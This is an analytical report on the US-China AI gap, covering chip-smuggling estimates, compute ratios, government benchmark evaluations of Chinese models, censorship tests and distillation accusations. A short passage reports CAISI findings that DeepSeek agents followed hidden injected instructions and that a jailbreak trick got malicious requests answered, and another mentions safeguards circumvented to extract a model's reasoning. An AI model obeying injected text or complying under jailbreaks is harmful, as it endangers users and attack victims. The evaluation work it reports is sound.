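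The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be as low as 17,500 or as high as 780,000. Some of its evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The stock that sellers mentioned implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

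Zakaria treated all 140,000 chips for 2024 as H100s, though CNAS had assumed that some were older A100s. He then simulated 2025 and got a median of 240,000 H100e. He raised that by 30%, to 312,000, after US prosecutors indicted people at the server maker Supermicro over an alleged plot to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips separately at two points: where they leave legitimate supply chains and where they reach buyers in China.

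Its estimate of diversion draws on allegations from indictments and news investigations. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and nearly nine tenths of that computing power comes from two cases. One is the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors allege that employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. The other is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia's checks at its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000.

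Epoch AI discounted these allegations because courts haven't yet tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. For example, the Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there. Epoch AI then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all diversion. This produced a median estimate of 530,000 H100e. A detection rate of 10% or 80% would produce a very different estimate, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the evidence couldn't show which rate was closer to the truth.

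The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger dealers from April to July 2025, when US restrictions had cut off the supply of H20s and the *Financial Times* reported over $1 billion in smuggled chips. It also added chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and bypass the resale market. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e, with an upper bound of 2.3 million.

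Epoch AI combined the two results in a weighted average and gave more weight to the diversion estimate because the indictments give specific quantities. Averaging also narrowed the range, which is fair only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors. However, five cases appear on both lists, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* investigation were also part of the Supermicro case.

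The estimates by CNAS, Zakaria and Epoch AI are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its resale estimate. Epoch AI's total is higher than Zakaria's partly because Epoch AI counted more chips, and partly because it assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the generation after Hopper. One Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

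Customs records provide evidence that doesn't come from prosecutors or reporters. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers could create this gap by hiding shipments from Malaysian customs but declaring them in China, where selling such chips is legal. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips at the same prices as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e.

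But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country. Some of the servers may also be the ones in the indictments. The Malaysian data makes large-scale smuggling more believable, but for these reasons the $3.2 billion shouldn't be added to Epoch AI's 660,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in six months of government records. It warned that its tally almost certainly understated the problem because it included only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

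Megaspeed also shows how the same chips could end up in two categories. Its missing chips were smuggled if they went to China, but they belong with the rented ones if they were in some other data centre in Southeast Asia with Chinese customers. An analyst who adds one source's smuggling estimate to another's rental estimate could count them twice. The US government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, but that doesn't show where the chips are.

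### The official Chinese figure

A reader of Zakaria's article asked whether an official Chinese figure would change his estimate. The reader linked to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration and said it put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

Converting this to H100e requires knowing the precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number it calculates with. Chips work faster at lower precision. An H100 reaches almost 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and almost 1 with 16-bit numbers. The official total would be about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit, but the figure the reader gave doesn't specify the precision.

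The official total is best compared with the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted inside China, because a national total would presumably exclude data centres abroad. The official total is close to that figure if converted at 16 bits and less than half of it if converted at 8 bits. Choosing 16 bits because it fits and then treating the match as confirmation would be circular. The official total may also leave out smuggled chips, in which case the comparable figure from Zakaria would be about 1.4 million. At either precision, the official total is not evidence that China has many times more computing power than outsiders believe.

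### From the country to the labs

A national total is a poor guide to what one lab can use, because the chips are spread among many companies and some are much better suited to training than others. By Zakaria's count, about half the computing power inside China comes from domestic chips, but Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the top Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

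Pilz and Khan (2026) project the computing capacity of individual labs in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They project an average of 1.37 million B300e for the top five US developers and 130,000 for the top five Chinese ones, a ratio of about 10.5 to 1.

The five Chinese developers have very different amounts of computing power. Pilz and Khan estimate that ByteDance's Seed has about 350,000 B300e, more than half of the five developers' total. The other four would average about 75,000, roughly an eighteenth of the American average. DeepSeek would have around 35,000, a tenth as much as Seed, but even that implies DeepSeek has grown considerably. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, so 35,000 B300e is nearly 90,000 H100e. The 50,000 chips people argued about in 2025 come to only about 25,000 H100e if 30,000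 of them were H20s.

Analysts have less evidence for estimating Chinese labs' compute than American labs'. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* models the compute use of five American developers and no Chinese labs, drawing on the developers' disclosures about power capacity, financial filings and analysis of their data centres.

Other authors give different ratios for the two countries as a whole. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the US has roughly seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. These estimates don't necessarily conflict with each other or with Pilz and Khan's, because the ratio depends heavily on what an analyst includes.

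Counting rented chips can by itself greatly change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimates that five large American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, which would be about 14 million H100e, or nearly eight times what Zakaria counted inside China. Adding the rented chips to China's total lowers the ratio to about five. Subtracting those owned by American companies from the American total lowers it a little further. Rhodium Group found a similar effect in its scenarios for 2027, where the American advantage doubles from 6 to 12 times if Washington strictly enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell China the H200.

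The choice of unit also matters, because H100e and B300e don't account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory. A chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. An H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second and an H100 about 3.35, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Measured by bandwidth, China's 1.5 million H20s would be worth about 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000. This alone would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to around 3.4 million.

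Calculating a new ratio would require converting the American fleet in the same way, and some American chips would gain from that too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory. The two chips therefore count the same in H100e, though the H200 is better at inference. Separate ratios for training and for serving users would be more informative, because China's disadvantage is probably larger in training. Corvino similarly wrote that China might have ample compute for inference and still be short of the best chips for training.

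Some analysts estimate data centres' power capacity instead of counting chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the US at the end of 2026, a ratio of only about 2.3 to 1. But data centres also run ordinary websites and business software, and less efficient chips do less work with the same power. Although buildings are easier to find than smuggled chips, earlier published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed 15-fold.

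### Who wants tighter controls

Several of these authors also want to change US policy. Zakaria called for rules requiring cloud companies to identify and report on their customers. C4ADS wants to close what it calls the enforcement gap. Pilz and Khan's aim, stated in their title, is to increase the American lead. Rhodium Group compared a stricter policy with a more transactional one, and concluded that either would first require the US to close off smuggling and unregulated renting. Epoch AI's smuggling report makes no policy recommendation.

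Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. He also said that China was "right behind us" in computing, which Blablová and Rahman disputed. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips in China.

An author's policy views could bias the numbers in either direction. Someone who favours tighter controls could cite a high smuggling estimate as proof that people are evading the current rules, or a large American lead as proof that controls work and should be strengthened. Parrack used the nine-to-one ratio to argue instead that the US has room to slow down its own AI development. Zakaria's proposal would at least help establish how many chips Chinese labs can use, because cloud companies' customer records would show how many Chinese firms rent.

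## How far behind? Government tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Counting chips can't show how good a lab's models are, so analysts also test the models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026, and CAISI ran it on cloud servers that month. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 trailed the best US models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months, and most other measures from 2026 fall between the two.

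### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI compared the models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) in five subject areas. OpenAI makes the GPT models in the table, and Anthropic makes Opus 4.6.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
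| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

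Labs train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model can then score well partly from memory. CAISI therefore included two held-out tests, whose tasks are not public. One is PortBench, which CAISI built itself and in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

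CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam scoring that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each subject equally. It then put the abilities on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

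GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 12.5. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of 93%. (CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which makes the multiple about 14 and the success rate still 93%.) On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. On an easy one that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6% of the time. A benchmark full of easy tasks would hardly separate the two models, which is roughly what happened with the three maths tests.

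To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older US model with about the same ability as V4. The closest was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The formula assumes that a model with a higher score is better at every task. V4 doesn't fit this assumption well. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and one of the science tests, but trailed it by 17 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 and 16 on PortBench. So the eight-month figure averages a small gap in some subjects with a much larger one in others. It also depends on CAISI's decision to weight the subjects equally.

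### Why DeepSeek's results implied two months

According to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond and got the same result, which suggests that DeepSeek didn't make up its scores.

The difference came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. Anyone who looked only at the science and maths rows of CAISI's table would also conclude that V4 was level with Opus 4.6. V4 did worse on tests DeepSeek's report had left out, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked these three because V4 did badly on them.

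In CAISI's tests, V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but only 44% on PortBench. This gap doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on the public tests, because GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%. Either both models were trained on the public test or PortBench is harder.

Broader evidence indicates that public benchmarks make the gap look smaller. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. For each benchmark, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold, such as 50%, to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so each threshold that o1-preview was the first closed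 model to pass and R1 the first open-weight model to pass counts as a gap of 4.3 months. Using only Chinese open-weight models gave nearly the same results from mid-2024 onwards.

The analysis suggests that developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests, deliberately or not. Its more innocent explanation is that people who run private tests often send their questions to outside companies that host Chinese models, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 itself.

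### Objections to the private tests

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or judge whether its tasks are fair, because CAISI keeps the test private so that it stays out of training data. CAISI had only promised to describe it in more detail later. CAISI's results are therefore more convincing where a public test supports them, but the public tests show a much smaller gap.

CAISI's scores also differ from others' scores on the same tests. A commenter under *How far behind are open models* noted that CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79% on ARC-AGI-2, while the official scores were about 69% and 85%. CAISI explained that it averages the tasks differently. Since both American models scored about six points lower under CAISI's method, V4 would probably still be well behind on the official scale, but its 46% isn't directly comparable to official scores.

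Private test questions may also be more exposed to some labs than to others. A tester can run an open-weight model privately, but has to send the questions to a closed model's developer. *How far behind are open models* warns that this exposure may have inflated closed models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, which would exaggerate their lead over open models.

CAISI gave all the models the same software tools and similar limits on how much text they could process, so that the results would be comparable. But equal treatment may not bring out each model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), another government body that tests models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it had probably slightly underestimated open-weight models because it hadn't tuned its setup for them.

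### One American model for the cost comparison

CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, because all others did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

This is a reasonable way to test whether an American model can match V4 on both quality and price. But excluding expensive models leaves out most of the alternatives a customer might consider. UK AISI instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, a closed model with similar hacking skills. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, about 45 times less. UK AISI used the developers' list prices, and the real cost may differ when another company hosts the model. Still, V4 can look slightly cheaper or much cheaper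 than American models, depending on which one it is compared with.

CAISI had also used a single reference model in September 2025, when it tested DeepSeek's V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the reference model as GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average for similar results. List prices were a poor guide because the comparison included the cost of retries and tool use, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explained. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, wrongly reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If GPT-5 mini costs 35% less than V3.1, V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5 mini.

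### Other measures of the gap

CAISI published a second estimate in July 2026, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for general ability and for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* use two different indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Stanford University's AI Index gives the gap as a percentage (The Next Web, April 2026).

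| Source | Model | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four subjects | About 6 months |
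| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Stanford AI Index, April 2026 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | Votes on the Arena website | 2.7% |

The 2.7% figure is the least informative of these. On Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's model scored 1,464, a 39-point gap that is 2.7% of the lower score. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing who wins. On the usual scale for such ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Opus 4.6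 about 56% of the time. That lead is small, but it reflects which answers people like, and both models can probably handle many of the questions.

The Next Web also wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating, so it can't be compared with the earlier figures, which are differences in benchmark scores.

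The table's three estimates for V4 Pro range from 2.2 to 8 months, and much of this variation comes from the choice of tasks. UK AISI found a gap of five months on short hacking tasks, but a larger one on a long simulated attack, where V4 did worse than a model seven months older. A change of tests can also affect the trend. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from about eight months to six in July, but the new set of benchmarks left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4, though the difference was within the margin of error.

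Two organisations can broadly agree about ability but give different estimates of the lag in months. In May, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had placed V4 level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best American model it tested. So Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight may reflect a similar difference in ability. The lag in months also depends on how quickly the leading labs were improving and which of their models first reached a given level.

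Epoch AI's October estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't show that the general gap had widened since May. Here again, the developer's figures look better than an outsider's. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind them on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

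Raschka's figure depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it would have been 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot first sold access to the model. Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, even if Kimi's performance stays the same.

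The estimated gap also depends on the index here. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's other index, two points above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka also pointed out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. All of these estimates concern models that developers had released or let testers use, so they may understate the American labs' internal lead.

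For most purposes, a range for a specific subject and date describes the gap better than a single number. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were about two to three months behind on a broad public index and six to seven months behind on hacking.

### Lutnick and the first DeepSeek evaluation

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation that September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

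The results were less one-sided than that. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software and hacking. But in scores CAISI republished in December 2025, V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on two maths tests and, narrowly, on a science test. MeriTalk noted CAISI's caution that its methods had limitations and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* that the tests did not cover DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week.

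Lutnick had a stronger case on security. CAISI tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, to see whether attackers could hijack them by hiding instructions in the material they read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running leading US models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. These findings don't apply to all Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the publicly available attacks it tried, though attacks designed for that model worked better.

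### Censorship tests

CAISI had no standard test for censorship, so it built one that measures how often a model's answers echo misleading Communist Party claims. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models.

The December evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found a larger difference between languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, about 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so the 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.

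CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July contain no censorship results.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, initially without the weights. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

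K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The top US models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness.

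However, that comparison was with the strongest US models. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, at about 41% on the same benchmark, and K3 was much closer to that. GLM-5.2 itself scored 21% in one report and 24% in the other, so small differences between the reports' scores don't mean much. The institutes also warned that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was unusually uncertain because it relied on this one benchmark.

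They also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so completing the attack wouldn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

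The institutes tested the US models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. An attacker could therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable US model that refuses, so K3's lower score is not good evidence that it is less dangerous.

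### Khanna's letter

On 13 August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, that the White House had forced out CAISI's leaders, and that CAISI could not publish some of its assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

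CAISI's public reports support the first of these complaints, because the last censorship results in its evaluations of major Chinese models date from December 2025. But the reports don't show whether CAISI stopped running the tests or withheld the results. In his letter, Khanna assumes that findings exist and asks whether CAISI will test future models for propaganda.

CAISI had lost leaders quickly. Collin Burns left in April after four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The letter is inconsistent about Fall, first saying that he resigned and then referring to reports that the White House had ousted him. Khanna opposes the administration and had a political reason to present the departures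 as a purge, but the turnover is a reasonable concern for anyone who relies on CAISI's work.

None of this shows that anyone changed CAISI's capability scores. UK AISI's results offer a partial check on those scores because they come from a different government. Both institutes independently found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Outsiders have no similar check on any censorship results CAISI may have.

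Khanna wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind, and argued from this that CAISI needed a permanent director. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as having "near-frontier performance" and called for an American alternative. Lutnick had said earlier that DeepSeek was far behind, and used that to argue against relying on foreign AI. The models had improved in the meantime, so these descriptions don't necessarily conflict, but readers need to know the test, model and date behind each one to interpret it.

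## US accusations of copying and military ties

Chinese labs stay within months of American ones with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Since early 2025, US officials and companies have argued that the labs do this partly by copying American models through unauthorised distillation. Some officials also link the labs to China's military. There is good evidence that some copying took place, but much less evidence about how much it contributed to the labs' progress. The published evidence of military ties is thin.

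### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models to build its own.

This finding rests on a letter from OpenAI and on meetings with American executives, whom the committee did not name. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It added that R1's phrasing and way of reasoning resembled its own models'. The committee quoted part of the letter but did not publish the full letter. It also wrote, without giving a source, that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases.

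OpenAI can see what its customers do, so its account of DeepSeek's behaviour is first-hand, though nobody outside the company can check it. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because the web is full of text generated by ChatGPT, and a lab that trains on web pages will pick some of it up. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, published in *Nature*, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with answers those models had generated.

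The word "unlawful" is also doubtful. The House Select Committee on the CCP supported it by quoting OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which isn't necessarily a crime. In a second report in April 2026, the committee said that it used "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" and that existing law did not clearly cover some of the conduct.

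The committee's Republican majority dropped some qualifications when it announced the first report. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material, and quoted the chairman calling the app "a weapon". The report cited a finding that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. The press release gave the figure as more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses, without limiting it to those topics.

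### Claims of military ties

*DeepSeek Unmasked* connects DeepSeek to the military mostly by association. Liang studied under Xiang Zhiyu, whose research includes drone swarms. DeepSeek works in a state-subsidised technology zone in Hangzhou. Researchers at the security firm Feroot also found code in DeepSeek's login page that links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

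The code is documented, and DeepSeek's privacy policy states that user data goes to China. But the committee admitted that the extent of any transmission to China Mobile was unconfirmed, while its summary stated that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data through this infrastructure. Even if DeepSeek does route data this way, using a telecoms company with military links is different from working for the military.

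In June 2025, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if verified, they would be weak evidence of cooperation, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. A military institute can download one, or pay a contractor to install it, without DeepSeek knowing. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutes. A contract or payment record naming DeepSeek as the supplier would support that claim, but the official produced neither.

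In January 2025, the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, saying it had advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

In its 2026 report, the committee extended the argument to everyone who reaches American models through Chinese resellers. It found that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the state. It concluded that every prompt and answer was accessible to entities that answer to the state, and that capabilities gained this way were "systematically absorbed" into military programmes. The claim about military programmes relies on China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology is also meant to serve the armed forces. That policy is a reason to look for transfers to the military, but the committee didn't identify any.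 Most Chinese businesses also depend on the same few networks, and a network operator normally can't read encrypted traffic, though the reseller can.

### What the American labs reported in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported attempts to distil their models. OpenAI told the committee that most of the activity it saw appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and said such attacks weren't limited to China.

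Anthropic gave the most detail, counting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which has attracted the most accusations, therefore accounted for under 1% of the exchanges.

These volumes are large enough to help train a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, and noted that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into other models. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total a little over 1 billion tokens, which could have helped DeepSeek with particular skills but would hardly account for a whole model. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and only those with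 Claude.

Anthropic's records show accounts and exchanges, but Anthropic had to infer who controlled the accounts and couldn't see what a lab did with the answers. Resellers make it harder to tell who is behind a request, because they mix many customers' requests together. The committee's 2026 report describes this trade using evidence that others can look up. For example, the reseller CloseAI advertises "model distillation training" on its website and serves Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. On the shopping site Taobao, the top listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions. Many of those buyers presumably just wanted to use Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, and an engineer at Alibaba might want the same.

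The White House took up the accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, but did not present it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Trump was due in Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

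By this time the accusers were also citing each other. Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, quoted the committee's 2025 finding to the committee as evidence. The committee's 2026 report said that its earlier investigation had "revealed" that DeepSeek's models benefited from extraction. All three sources rest mostly on OpenAI's letter.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, Zhipu and the Shanghai startup StepFun to the three that Anthropic had named. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. They listed the American models each company had used and the skills it wanted. They wrote, for instance,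 that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

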